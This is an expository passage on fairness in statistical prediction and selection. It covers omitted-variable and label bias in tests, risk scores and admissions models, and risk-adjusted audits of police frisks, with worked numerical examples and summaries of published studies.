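An omitted variable can also make a sound test look biased. Cleary's method compares the groups' regression lines, and researchers often apply it to each predictor separately, which leaves out all the others. Sackett, Laczo and Lippe (2003), in *Differential prediction and the use of multiple predictors*, examined the effect of this omission with data from Project A, a US Army research programme on selecting soldiers. They examined 79 combinations of a personality measure and a measure of performance. In the usual analysis, Black and white soldiers' lines had different intercepts in 45 cases and different slopes in 7. When they added a general factor from the aptitude tests that the armed forces give to recruits, the conclusion about the intercept changed in 32 cases and the conclusion about the slope changed in 3.

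Suppose that groups A and B score alike on a personality test, but aptitude also affects performance and group B has lower average aptitude. A regression line based on personality alone then overpredicts group B's performance. Adding aptitude to the model removes the overprediction. The personality test is not at fault, but an organisation that selected on personality alone would still make those errors. Predictive bias is a property of the whole set of predictors, so a test for bias should use the same predictors as the organisation.

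*On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (Dahlke and Sackett, 2021) recommends that, if a high score on one predictor can make up for a low score on another, researchers test the combined score used to decide who gets in. The combined score can still leave out an important variable, and college admissions is probably the most disputed case.

### Why tests overpredict minority performance

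Cleary found that Black students' grades were overpredicted at one college, and this became the standard finding. *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010) lists studies of jobs and education in the United States, the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa that found equal slopes and, where the intercepts differed, a lower intercept for the minority. The largest American study, by Mattern and Patterson in 2013, covered 654,696 students, and its common line consistently overpredicted Black students' first-year grades.

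Researchers disagree even about whether ability tests underpredict or overpredict the job performance of Hispanic workers. *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2023) describes a 2020 meta-analysis in which the tests often underpredicted it, and a 2023 reply, using 119 other studies, in which they overpredicted it. Much of the disagreement concerns *range restriction*. Researchers have performance data only for people an employer hired, and these people differ less from one another than applicants do. The two teams corrected for this differently.

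The omitted-variable explanation of overprediction is that, compared with other students with the same test scores, minority students have on average fewer of the other advantages that help students earn good grades. Aguinis and Culpepper name opportunity to learn, being the first in the family to attend college, academic advice and the rigour of courses as omitted variables. Suppose that, at every test score, first-generation students make up 50% of group B but 20% of group A, and earn 0.2 grade points less than other students, whatever their race. B's average grade at each score is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 points lower than A's.

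Omitted variables can also change the slope. In Aguinis and Culpepper's formula, the slope in group g is

b_g = β_g ρ_g + ν_g,

where β_g is the effect of the true score on grades and ρ_g is the test's reliability. The last term, ν_g, is the covariance between the true score and everything omitted that affects grades, divided by the variance of the test score. If a college tutors its weaker B students, and each point lower on the test brings help worth 0.1 grade points, ν_B is −0.1. With a perfectly reliable test and β = 0.5, B's slope falls from 0.5 to 0.4. An analyst might conclude that the test is less valid for group B, when the tutoring has simply worked.

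#### Rival explanations

Random error in the test also produces overprediction for a group with a lower average, as explained earlier. Aguinis and Culpepper report that when they and two colleagues allowed for this error in an analysis published in 2019, nearly a quarter of the significant intercept differences stopped being significant. Most of the differences therefore need another explanation.

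The error may instead be in the grades, either because of the harsh grading mentioned earlier or because students choose courses of different difficulty. In 1990, Young adjusted grades for course difficulty and found that the tests predicted the adjusted grades more accurately.

Admission can create a difference between groups that did not exist among applicants. Suppose that applicants with a given test score are spread evenly over five levels of motivation, from 0 to 4, in both groups, and the college judges motivation from essays. If it admits A applicants from level 2 upwards and B applicants from level 1 upwards, admitted students average 3 in A and 2.5 in B. If each level is worth 0.1 grade points, B students will earn 0.05 points less than A students with the same score. A college that demanded more of B applicants would produce underprediction in the same way. The standard corrections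 for range restriction do not remove this effect. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016) explain in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* that these corrections assume grades are missing at random, which fails if the college selected on an unrecorded quality that affects grades.

A test that marks B students down should underpredict their grades rather than overpredict them. The 2019 analysis found evidence of such a bias in the SAT's mathematics section. It rejected measurement invariance in 74.5% of the college cohorts in which it compared Black and white students. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation below white students with the same standing on the common factor. This estimate depends on the other measures being sound anchors. If the estimate is right, the causes of overprediction must be strong enough to offset this bias and still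 produce the overprediction observed.

In *Revival of Test Bias Research*, Aguinis and colleagues question the finding itself. They simulated nearly 16 billion samples and concluded that Cleary's method tends to miss real differences in slope and to find intercept differences in the minority's favour where none exist. One reason is that samples are small. According to reviews, the median hiring-test study has roughly 70 to 110 people, far too few to compare slopes.

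Their criticism of one large study is less convincing. Rotundo and Sackett compared 17,020 white workers with 6,296 Black workers and found no difference in slope. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that the study had only a 5.1% chance of detecting one. But they based this on the correlations observed in the study, 0.15 and 0.14, and hardly any study could detect a difference that small. The calculation does not show that Rotundo and Sackett were likely to miss a large difference.

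#### What the data can decide

A regression of grades on test scores gives one intercept and one slope for each group. Omitted variables, unreliable tests, unfair grading and selective admission can all change these numbers, so the regression cannot show which of them caused a difference between groups, however many students it includes. Researchers have to measure the suspected cause and see whether the difference shrinks after accounting for it.

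Women typically earn higher college grades than men with the same admission-test score, and researchers have had some success in finding omitted variables that help explain the gap. Noftle, Kling and Robins (2012), in *Why Do Standardized Tests Underpredict Women's Academic Performance?*, attributed part of it to women's greater conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and hard-working. Keiser, Sackett and colleagues (2016), in *Why Women Perform Better in College Than Admission Scores Would Predict*, compared this explanation with the claim that women choose easier courses. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that in records of nearly 400,000 students, course choice accounted for no more than 9% of the gap, much less than conscientiousness did. A later study of 5,400 students, *Personality Aspects and the Underprediction of Women's Academic Performance*,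 also found that omitted personality traits contributed to the bias.

The evidence on race is less direct. Aguinis and colleagues' 2016 study compared 29,734 Black and 304,372 white students in 247 college cohorts. The difference in prediction varied between cohorts more than artefacts such as sample size and range restriction could explain. Local causes such as grading and tutoring would produce that variation, but a fault in the test alone would probably affect most colleges alike. Dahlke and Sackett, using College Board data, found that the familiar pattern generalised. Both findings can be true if the difference usually runs in the same direction but varies in size.

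Aguinis and Culpepper later used the same cohorts to compare three models: one regression line for everyone, separate intercepts for each group, and separate intercepts and slopes for each group. The third model scored best in all 247 Black–white comparisons and all 264 Latino–white ones on the Akaike information criterion, which weighs how well a model fits against how many parameters it has.

Such a perfect record is surprising, because the average cohort had about 120 Black students and chance alone should have let a simpler model win sometimes. In the paper's simulations of 1,000 people, 10% of them from the minority, the model with a common slope had the better average fit when the true slopes differed only slightly. The result also doesn't show how large the differences are, and Dahlke and Sackett emphasise their size. Aguinis and Culpepper reply that a small average difference still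 matters to an applicant whom a college rejected because of it. But they did not measure the omitted variables either, so their explanation of why the lines differ is still a list of plausible causes. The College Board, which owns the SAT, funded Dahlke and Sackett's study, and Sackett has consulted for the Board.

### A variable that matters to only one group

A model can be right on average for both groups and make many more mistakes in one than in the other. Suppose 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have a disease. Hospital records contain one risk factor, which is equally common in both sexes but predicts the disease much better in men.

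| | Men with the factor | Men without | Women with the factor | Women without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| Ill | 16 | 4 | 7 | 13 |

A model that is not given people's sex predicts a 46% risk for the 50 people with the factor and an 11% risk for everyone else. Its average prediction is 20% for each sex, which is correct. But if the hospital examines the 50 people with the highest predicted risk, it finds 16 of the 20 ill men and only 7 of the 20 ill women.

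Adding sex to the model changes the estimates but not the decisions. The estimated risk for people with the factor becomes 64% for men and 28% for women, and for people without it, 5% for men and 17% for women, so the same 50 people still come first. The hospital needs a variable that helps it tell which women are ill. Suppose it starts recording a second factor, and 15 of the 75 women without the first factor have it. If 10 of those 15 are ill, examining all 15 as well would raise the number of ill women the hospital finds from 7 to 17.

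Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, gave this problem a general form. They split the difference between two groups' average losses into three parts:

gap = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|.

*Noise* is the loss that remains with the best possible prediction from the recorded variables. *Bias*, in this statistical sense, is the loss from a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. *Variance* is the loss from having a limited training sample. More data reduces variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias, but only new variables reduce noise. If noise differs between the groups, a model without new variables can give them equal losses only by adding bias or variance to the best possible predictions.

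In the disease example, the best rule for guessing who is ill uses the first factor for men and predicts that every woman is healthy. It is wrong about 13 men and 20 women. With the second factor, mistakes about women fall to 15.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a census dataset of 32,561 people, in which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men. Increasing the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap by 40%, so part of the gap came from variance. They then looked for groups where a new variable might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men, which suggests that splitting this broad category into narrower ones would help.

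In hospital notes from 25,879 intensive-care patients, the error in predicting deaths among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across five ethnic groups. Some of that range may be due to chance, since the smallest group had only about 570 patients in all, and fewer still had cancer. Chen and colleagues did not collect any of the additional variables they recommended looking for, so the study did not test whether adding them would reduce the differences in error.

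*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) confirms that variables often predict better in one group than in another. It compared how much single variables could improve predictions for different groups of workers across American states. In North Dakota, age was about ten times as predictive for non-white workers as for white workers. In 86% of states, knowing whether someone heads a household had extremely unequal predictive value across racial groups.

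*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) gives clinicians a more systematic way to find the patients for whom a risk model works badly. In simulations, the method was more likely to identify the variable behind the problem when there were more patients and when the unfairness was more severe. The method can only search variables already in the records. A hospital can use it to decide which patients to study, but somebody who knows the disease has to suggest which variables are missing.

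### Collecting more variables

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, show that a large set of predictors may help little if it lacks the right information. They built models to find students at risk of failing in Virginia's community colleges. One used 287 predictors to estimate whether a student would complete a course. Among the 30% of cases with the lowest predictions, 53.8% of white students succeeded, compared with 47.2% of Black students. The model also overpredicted Black students' success within narrow bands of the score. Overprediction does harm here because the colleges would use low scores to decide who gets extra help. Correcting the error would have increased the number of Black students in the lowest tenth of scores by about 23%.

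Bird and colleagues ruled out two common explanations. The bias remained when they fitted separate models to popular courses and when they trained on equal numbers of Black and non-Black students. But the bias was more than twice as large among first-term students, for whom the colleges had no earlier grades, and Black students were more likely to be in their first term. That fits an omitted variable, although returning students also differ from new ones in other ways, since many who struggle have already left.

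Adding race reduced the bias in this model but slightly increased it in a second one, which predicted degrees. Bird and colleagues recommend collecting high-school transcripts or surveying new students, but did not try either. There is some evidence from medicine that such data can help. In the diabetes study described earlier, patients' own reports of their illnesses almost eliminated the gap for people with cost problems.

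Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, argue on theoretical grounds that developers should start with every potentially relevant variable, including sensitive ones, because deleting variables early can hide patterns in minority groups. The lead author works at UniCredit, a bank, and banks have their own reasons to want more data. They acknowledge that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires organisations to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose. Their advice conflicts less with this rule if developers have to show that a variable helps, not just that it might prove useful one day. An employer could test client skill in a few hundred applicants and keep the test only if it reduced the errors for group B. Chen and colleagues likewise advise estimating a variable's value before collecting it on a large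 scale.

The opposite policy is to avoid data that reveal group membership. *FairBED* (2026) describes a method that penalises such data when choosing which cases to collect. This can narrow the gap between groups, but the model loses accuracy because the characteristics that distinguish groups often carry legitimate information about the outcome.

Adding a variable can also add bias. In research, where students have little reason to lie, conscientiousness helps to explain women's grades. On an application form, anyone could choose the answers that look hard-working, and applicants with expensive coaching would do this best. Other variables describe a person's surroundings. In Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Algorithmic Bias Continues to Impact Minoritized Students*, the engineer Hadis Anahideh suggests adding measures of campus climate, such as the percentage of Black faculty, to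 models of student success. That could direct support to students at unwelcoming colleges. A lender using the same model would penalise those students for where they study.

Adding an accurate, relevant variable can widen the gap between groups' errors if leaving it out had offset another omission. Suppose that performance also depends on a third quality, W, again with a weight of 0.5, and that B applicants average 0.6 higher than A applicants on Z but 0.6 lower on W. A model with X alone is right on average for both groups, because the two omissions cancel. If the employer adds a perfect measure of Z but still lacks W, the model overpredicts B's performance by about 0.14 and underpredicts A's by the same amount, assuming that Z and W are unrelated within each group and have a standard deviation of 1. Its predictions for individuals improve, but it now favours B, so the employer has to check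 each group's errors again after every addition.

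## Including an irrelevant variable

Since leaving out a variable can make a score unfair, many developers give the model every variable they have. In Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024), the law professor Julian Nyarko says researchers would want to use sunspots, shoe size or the price of coffee if these predicted reoffending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes the usual defence of this approach, which is that a learning algorithm will use a helpful variable and harmlessly discard a useless one.

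An algorithm fits the recorded outcome, so it gives weight to any variable that correlates with that outcome in the training data after accounting for the other predictors. A variable with no bearing on ability can receive weight by chance, or because it affects the recorded outcome but not the true one. It can also enter the score unnoticed as part of another predictor.

### Chance

Suppose that the employer's test and ratings are free of bias, and that the model also receives a column for whether each applicant played a team sport at school. Half of the past workers did. Sport has nothing to do with performance, but in any finite file the athletes will have slightly higher or lower ratings than other workers with the same test result. If ratings vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the weight on sport is

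10/(0.5 × √n),

where n is the number of past workers. That is 2 points with 100 workers and 0.2 points with 10,000. If 70% of A applicants and 30% of B applicants played, a weight of 2 puts the groups 0.8 points apart at equal ability, in A's favour or B's depending on luck. With 10,000 workers, the typical gap is 0.08 points.

The harm grows with the number of irrelevant variables. Adding 50 of them to a least-squares model fitted to 100 workers roughly doubles the squared error for new applicants, but with 10,000 workers it increases the error by only about half a percent. So including every available variable does little harm if the extra variables are pure noise and the dataset is large. The employer can also detect the problem by testing the model on new cases, because chance patterns in the training data do not recur there.

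### Construct-irrelevant variance

Psychometricians use the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. The unfamiliar software in the first version of the work sample is one source of it. Here the irrelevant variable is part of the test result itself, so a developer cannot remove it by deleting a column or adding more data.

The SAT had a well-known example in its scoring rule. Until the College Board redesigned the test, a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question cost a quarter of a point, and Inside Higher Ed describes how students worked out when they had eliminated enough options to make a guess worthwhile. With five options, a blind guess gains nothing on average:

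1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.

A student who can rule out two of the five does better by guessing, because the expected gain is

1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 of a point.

Suppose two students each know the answers to 40 of 60 questions and can rule out two options on each of the other 20. The student who guesses on those 20 averages 43.3 points, while the student who leaves them blank gets 40. If 30% of group A and 60% of group B leave such questions blank, group B averages 1 point less than group A at equal knowledge, which is measurement bias.

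It is less clear how much this happened in practice. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* cites earlier research which found that penalties for wrong answers give different scores to equally able students who differ in risk aversion, and that this may disadvantage women if they are more cautious. The study's own evidence is about unanswered questions. Men and women left different numbers of questions blank in an exam with a penalty, and a format that gives credit for ruling out options significantly narrowed the difference.

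*Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* cites a contrary result. On a test built from SAT questions, first-year university men outscored women when there was no penalty for guessing. The difference was no longer significant when students also had to rate their confidence in each answer, which works much like a penalty. However, a gap in average scores doesn't prove bias, and a gap in the number of questions left blank shows that men and women behave differently but not how much this affects their scores.

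In 2014 the College Board announced that it would drop the penalty for wrong answers and count only right ones. The aim was to remove some of the strategy from test-taking (Education Week, 2014). A guess can no longer lose points, so the best strategy is obvious, but the change does not help a student who still leaves questions blank. Without the penalty, the guesser in the example averages 46.7 points and the cautious student still gets 40, so the gap between them doubles. The reform reduces bias only if cautious students learn that they should answer every question.

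A college that kept the old test could have corrected for caution by adding the number of blanks to its model. Every student in the example is unsure of exactly 20 questions, so the number of blanks is unrelated to knowledge. But a model trained on a sound outcome would learn to add a sixth of a point to the total for each blank, which would make the score a much better measure of knowledge. A variable unrelated to the construct can therefore improve a score by removing something irrelevant from another predictor.

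#### An automated scorer

Software that scores text can pick up irrelevant features of the wording. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) documented a case in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions cycle, each of which admissions officers had given a score between 4 and 20. They used an OpenAI model to convert each applicant's résumé, essays, transcripts and letters of recommendation into about 1,000 numbers, known as an *embedding*, and trained a regression to predict the officers' scores from these numbers.

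The researchers then had a language model rewrite each application twice, once to read as a man's and once as a woman's. It changed the name, pronouns, titles, words such as "son" and "daughter", and the names of single-sex organisations, but not the qualifications. On average, the male version scored 0.67 points lower. Most applicants had between 10 and 17 points, so the difference is enough to matter near a cutoff.

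The difference practically vanished when Isley and colleagues gave the regression a fuller description of each applicant's academic record and experience, so the officers do not seem to have caused it. Most likely, the embedding captured academic performance poorly, and gendered wording partly made up for the missing information. That made the wording informative even though it had no bearing on an applicant's quality.

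### Variables that predict only the recorded outcome

Now suppose the employer's supervisors like athletes and rate them 5 points higher than other workers who do the job equally well. Sport is still irrelevant to ability, but it predicts the ratings, so the model gives it a weight of 5, and A applicants score on average 0.4 × 5 = 2 points more than equally able B applicants. More data only brings the weight closer to 5, and testing the model on new ratings from the same supervisors would support that weight. Deleting the sport column makes the model worse at predicting the ratings but better at predicting ability.

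In that example the test measured ability perfectly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider a harder situation, in which the same irrelevant influence affects both the outcome and a predictor. They study the risk scores that American judges may consult when deciding whether to detain someone after an arrest. Developers train these scores on later arrests and convictions, which depend on where the police are as well as on whether people commit crimes. The paper cites a study of Seattle, where concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did.

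#### A linear model of arrests

Let Z be the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ the person's criminal behaviour in two successive periods, and A₀ and A₁ the arrests in those periods. The model is

B₀ = βZ + U₀ and B₁ = βZ + U₁,

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + V₀ and A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + V₁.

α is the direct effect of policing on arrests, γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests, and β is the relation between neighbourhood and behaviour. The V terms are independent noise. U₀ and U₁ have a covariance of δ, so people who offended more in the first period tend to offend more in the second. Every main variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

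Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and varied β. They compared a simple model, which predicts future arrests from past arrests, with a complex one that also uses neighbourhood. The table shows the case β = 0, in which people behave the same on average wherever they live. Errors are root mean squared errors. Nobody could build the model in the last row in practice, because it requires a record of actual behaviour.

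| Model | Weight on past arrests | Weight on neighbourhood | Error for arrests | Error for behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | – | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simple, trained on arrests | 0.22 | – | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| Complex, trained on arrests | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.914 | 1.068 |
| Complex, trained on behaviour | 0.19 | −0.08 | 1.003 | 0.985 |

Adding neighbourhood considerably improves the prediction of arrests, but the complex model predicts behaviour less well than giving everyone the same score. A developer who checked the model against arrest records would see only the improvement.

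The weight on neighbourhood in the last row is negative. Neighbourhood has no relation to behaviour on its own, but it helps to interpret an arrest record, much as the number of blanks helps to interpret a test total. Suppose the average person in these records commits 20 offences a year in either kind of neighbourhood, and police make an arrest for one offence in five where policing is heavy and one in 20 where it is light. If two people each have two arrests, the one from the heavily policed area has probably committed about 10 offences and the other about 40.

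If only 40% of each person's distance from the average carries over, the first will commit 16 offences next year and the second 28. Police will arrest the first 16/5 = 3.2 times on average and the second 28/20 = 1.4 times. If a model trained on arrests includes the neighbourhood, it correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, and a judge who reads this as a prediction of crime will detain the wrong person. Without the neighbourhood, the model gives both the same score, which is also inaccurate but does not rank them in the wrong order.

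#### The general condition

The paper's Theorem 1 covers any outcome and any set of predictors. Write T for the true outcome, Y for the recorded one, r(X) = E[Y ∣ X] for the simple model's prediction and r(X, Z) = E[Y ∣ X, Z] for the complex model's. The complex model's mean squared error on the true outcome, minus the simple model's, is

E[Var(Y ∣ X)] − E[Var(Y ∣ X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(r(X, Z), T ∣ X)].

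The first two terms together are the amount by which Z improves the prediction of the recorded outcome. This amount is never negative, and it adds to the complex model's error. Using Z spreads out the predictions for people with the same X, and the spread increases the error unless it follows the true outcome. The last term measures whether it does. In the arrest model with β = 0, the first two terms come to 0.115. The covariance is −0.024, so the last term adds 0.047, and the squared error rises by 0.162.

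Corollary 1 gives a simpler rule for a single added variable that enters the prediction linearly, as r(X, Z) = f(X) + cZ. The developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, its average covariance with the true outcome is zero or has the opposite sign to its average covariance with the recorded outcome. In the employer's file, sport has zero covariance with ability among people with the same test result, so the rule excludes it.

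The corollary states a sufficient condition, and a variable that fails it can still do harm. In the linear case the change in squared error works out as

c² Var(Z ∣ X) − 2c Cov(T, Z ∣ X).

This is negative only if the weight Z would get from training on the true outcome has the same sign as c and is more than half its size. In the arrest model, with the other parameters at 0.4, the signs differ only when β is below about 0.09, but leaving out the neighbourhood is still better until β reaches about 0.38. A score trained on arrests should therefore include the neighbourhood only if where people live affects their behaviour almost as strongly as it directly affects their arrests.

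If the recorded outcome equals the true one plus noise that is unrelated to all the predictors, adding a variable cannot make the best prediction of the true outcome worse. Danesi and colleagues advise starting with every potentially relevant variable. This advice holds when errors in the outcome are random in this way, but can fail when they are systematic.

### Two case studies

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then analyzed real records of 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Their simple model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, the kind of information many existing risk scores use. The complex model also included whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

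Since nobody has a record of who really offended, the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a probability of offending whose log odds were

−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ,

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending in a lightly policed district. In a heavily policed one, the chance is 31% if ρ is −0.5 and 55% if ρ is 0.5. The researchers varied ρ and measured how well each model ranked offenders above non-offenders. The simple model did better whenever ρ was negative, and the complex model did better only once ρ was sufficiently positive.

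This demonstration shows what follows from each assumption but contains no evidence about which value of ρ is correct. The argument about arrest records makes a negative value plausible. But police may also concentrate where more people commit crimes, and poverty or a lack of work could raise both offending and policing, which would push ρ upwards. Someone who believes these upward effects are stronger has no reason, on accuracy alone, to exclude the district.

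The other case study uses the synthetic patient data from Obermeyer's team. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future medical costs, one with all 150 predictors and one with only the 128 that describe current health, leaving out past costs, sex, race and age. They took the patients each model ranked highest and counted how many had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. At every programme size they tried, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

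The omitted variables, such as past spending and age, are related to illness, but they predicted who would use care better than who would need it. The comparison removed 22 predictors at once, so it does not show which of them caused the harm. Need is again measured by counting diagnoses, and if doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the larger model was probably even worse for them than the comparison suggests.

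### Choosing variables without the true outcome

A developer can compute the covariance between a candidate variable and the recorded outcome from the file. Corollary 1 also requires the covariance with the true outcome, which the developer can't compute without data on that outcome. If the developer had those data, the obvious choice would be to train on them. The decision to include a variable therefore depends on a belief about how the records arose, as does the bank's choice of remedy in Baumann's simulations.

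Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest several ways to make that belief less arbitrary. An organisation can measure a small sample more accurately. The employer might have trained assessors watch 300 workers for a day, which is too few to build a new model but probably enough to see whether athletes really do better work. When no such sample is possible, as with crime, a developer can simulate the true outcome under a range of assumptions and see which variables are worth including under all of them. The researchers also advise particular caution with variables that have no direct connection to the risk, because these usually add little accuracy and may add bias.

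Isley and colleagues turned that advice into a procedure. They asked admissions staff what matters in an application, drew up 396 measures from the answers, and had language models grade each application on them. The measures include course grades, seniority at work and the strength of recommendations, but no demographic data. The researchers then deliberately made the recorded scores unfair by adding an average of b points to every man's score and subtracting an average of b points from every woman's, and trained models on the altered scores.

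Their formula for what the model based on embeddings should learn is

−0.67 + 2b × 0.912.

The first number is the difference between the male and female versions without added bias. The factor 0.912 is how much the rewriting changes the probability, estimated from the embedding, that an applicant is a man. At b = 1, the male version should score about 1.2 points higher, and the measured values followed the formula closely. At b = 2.5, a programme that admitted the top fifth would have taken almost no women.

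A model restricted to the 396 measures gave the two versions almost the same score at every level of bias. The models with embeddings predicted the altered scores more accurately than the restricted model did, but the original scores less accurately, as Theorem 1 would suggest. The original scores came from real decisions, unlike the simulated arrests, but the experiment had to treat those decisions as correct.

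Restricting which variables a model uses does not make the remaining weights fair. In an example from Isley and colleagues, women do more public service and the recorded scores undervalue women, so the model gives public service too little weight, even though it is a legitimate criterion. The effect was small in their experiment, where the share of women admitted stayed stable under heavy bias. It could be larger where legitimate qualifications differ more between groups.

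### The same error in audits of discrimination

An auditor who wants to know whether an organisation discriminates must also choose which variables to include. Auditors usually run a regression that predicts the decision from group membership, with other variables as controls, and treat any remaining weight on group membership as a sign of discrimination. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, explain how this method can overstate or understate discrimination.

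Suppose an employer promotes everyone who passes a sound test of skill, and 60 of 100 workers in group A and 40 of 100 in group B pass. An auditor without the test results would find a 20-percentage-point gap in promotion rates and, because of omitted-variable bias, might report discrimination even though the employer applied the same relevant standard to everyone.

Now suppose that the groups are equally able and the employer promotes all workers with a high-school diploma and no others, although the diploma makes no difference to the work. In group A, 80 of 100 workers have one, and in group B, 40 of 100 do. If the auditor controls for the diploma, the gap of 40 points disappears, because workers with the same diploma status are treated the same in both groups. Controlling for the diploma makes the unfair rule look like a legitimate reason for the gap. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls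 this *included-variable bias*.

He based the argument on a real case. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with performance and that the requirement was illegal, whatever the company's motive. This is the doctrine of *disparate impact*, which concerns unjustified effects on a group. A regression that controlled for the diploma would have hidden the violation. Such a regression is better suited to detecting *disparate treatment*, in which race itself influences the decision. It can fail there too, because a decision-maker may choose an irrelevant criterion to exclude a group. For example, lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, and controlling for neighbourhood would have hidden the discrimination.

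One alternative is to compare outcomes instead of using controls. The economist Gary Becker argued that if a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank must be holding Black applicants to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose some white applicants have a 95% chance of repaying, some Black applicants have a 99% chance, and everyone else has a 50% chance. A bank that lends to anyone above 90% holds all applicants to the same standard, yet its white borrowers repay 95% of the time and its Black borrowers 99%. A group's repayment rate depends on how far its borrowers are above the cutoff as well as on the cutoff itself.

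### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung and colleagues propose comparing people who are equally qualified for the decision, and their method has three steps. The auditor begins by estimating each person's risk μ from everything on record, which for a police search means

μ = P(police would find a weapon ∣ all recorded variables, race).

The model learns this from the people police searched. The estimate includes race because leaving out a protected attribute can distort the estimate. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignored sex would overstate women's risk.

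In the next step the auditor fits a regression of the decision on group and estimated risk alone:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = κ_g + h(μ),

where p is the chance of a search, h describes how that chance changes with risk, and κ_g is the difference between group g and a reference group. An irrelevant variable such as the diploma now has no influence, because it does not change the estimated risk. Each relevant variable counts only as far as it predicts the outcome.

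The last step deals with omitted variables. Officers do not write down everything they see, so the people they searched may have been more suspicious than recorded. The auditor assumes a hidden yes-or-no factor that raises both the odds of a search and the odds of finding a weapon. The auditor then limits the factor's strength and recalculates κ_g for every combination of strength and frequency within that limit. The lowest and highest values form a range.

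#### New York's pedestrian stops

The researchers applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may *frisk* someone they have stopped, meaning pat down their outer clothing, if they believe the person is carrying a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The researchers estimated risk with a model built from the 2008 and 2009 stops, then measured the disparities in the later stops. The table gives each group's odds of being frisked relative to those of white pedestrians.

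| Controls | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded variables | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for everything removes most of the raw disparity, but controlling only for risk increases it, because the white pedestrians whom police stopped were the most likely to be armed. The model estimated that 2.7% of them carried a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black pedestrians and 1.7% of the Hispanic ones. The difference between the second row and the third comes from variables such as "furtive movements", a reason that officers could tick on the form. Like the diploma, this variable was irrelevant: it was associated with race and with the decision to frisk but hardly predicted weapons.

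Jung and colleagues tested their risk-adjusted method on artificial data with known disparities. They generated 10 million stops where the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded circumstances and not on race. Because those circumstances were poorly matched to risk, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had 1.6 and 1.7 times the odds of a frisk at equal risk. The regression with all controls found almost no disparity. This was correct for disparate treatment, since the simulated officers ignored race, but it missed the disparate impact. The risk-adjusted estimates were nearly identical to the true values.

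To set a limit on the hidden factor's effect, the researchers deleted 20 variables about the circumstances of the stop from the artificial data. When they assumed the factor could triple both odds, the resulting range included the true disparities. With the same limit, the disparities in the real data remained for both groups, with and without controls for location.

A single figure can hide a disparity that changes direction with risk. Police frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black pedestrians, but the order reversed at high risk, so a comparison of these two groups depends on how the auditor averages over risk levels. The comparison with white pedestrians does not have this problem, because police frisked both minorities more often at every risk level. Another weakness is that the analysis covers only people whom police had already stopped. If officers stopped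 Black and Hispanic pedestrians on weaker evidence, as the lower rates of weapons suggest, the frisk figures leave out part of the burden on them.

Another problem is that the risk estimate uses race. When one group has a higher average risk that the other variables do not explain, the method treats that average as a legitimate reason to search its members more. The employer in an earlier section who set a higher bar for group B because of its lower average ability would pass such an audit. In New York, the minority groups had lower average risk, so including race in the estimate did not justify searching their members more.

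The method's first step is also a kitchen-sink model, which is safe only because whether a search finds a weapon is measured well. An audit of bail decisions would have to estimate risk from something like later arrests. Adding the neighbourhood could then raise the estimated risk of people from heavily policed areas above their true risk, and a judge who detained more of them would appear to be responding to danger.

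## Variables that stand in for a protected attribute

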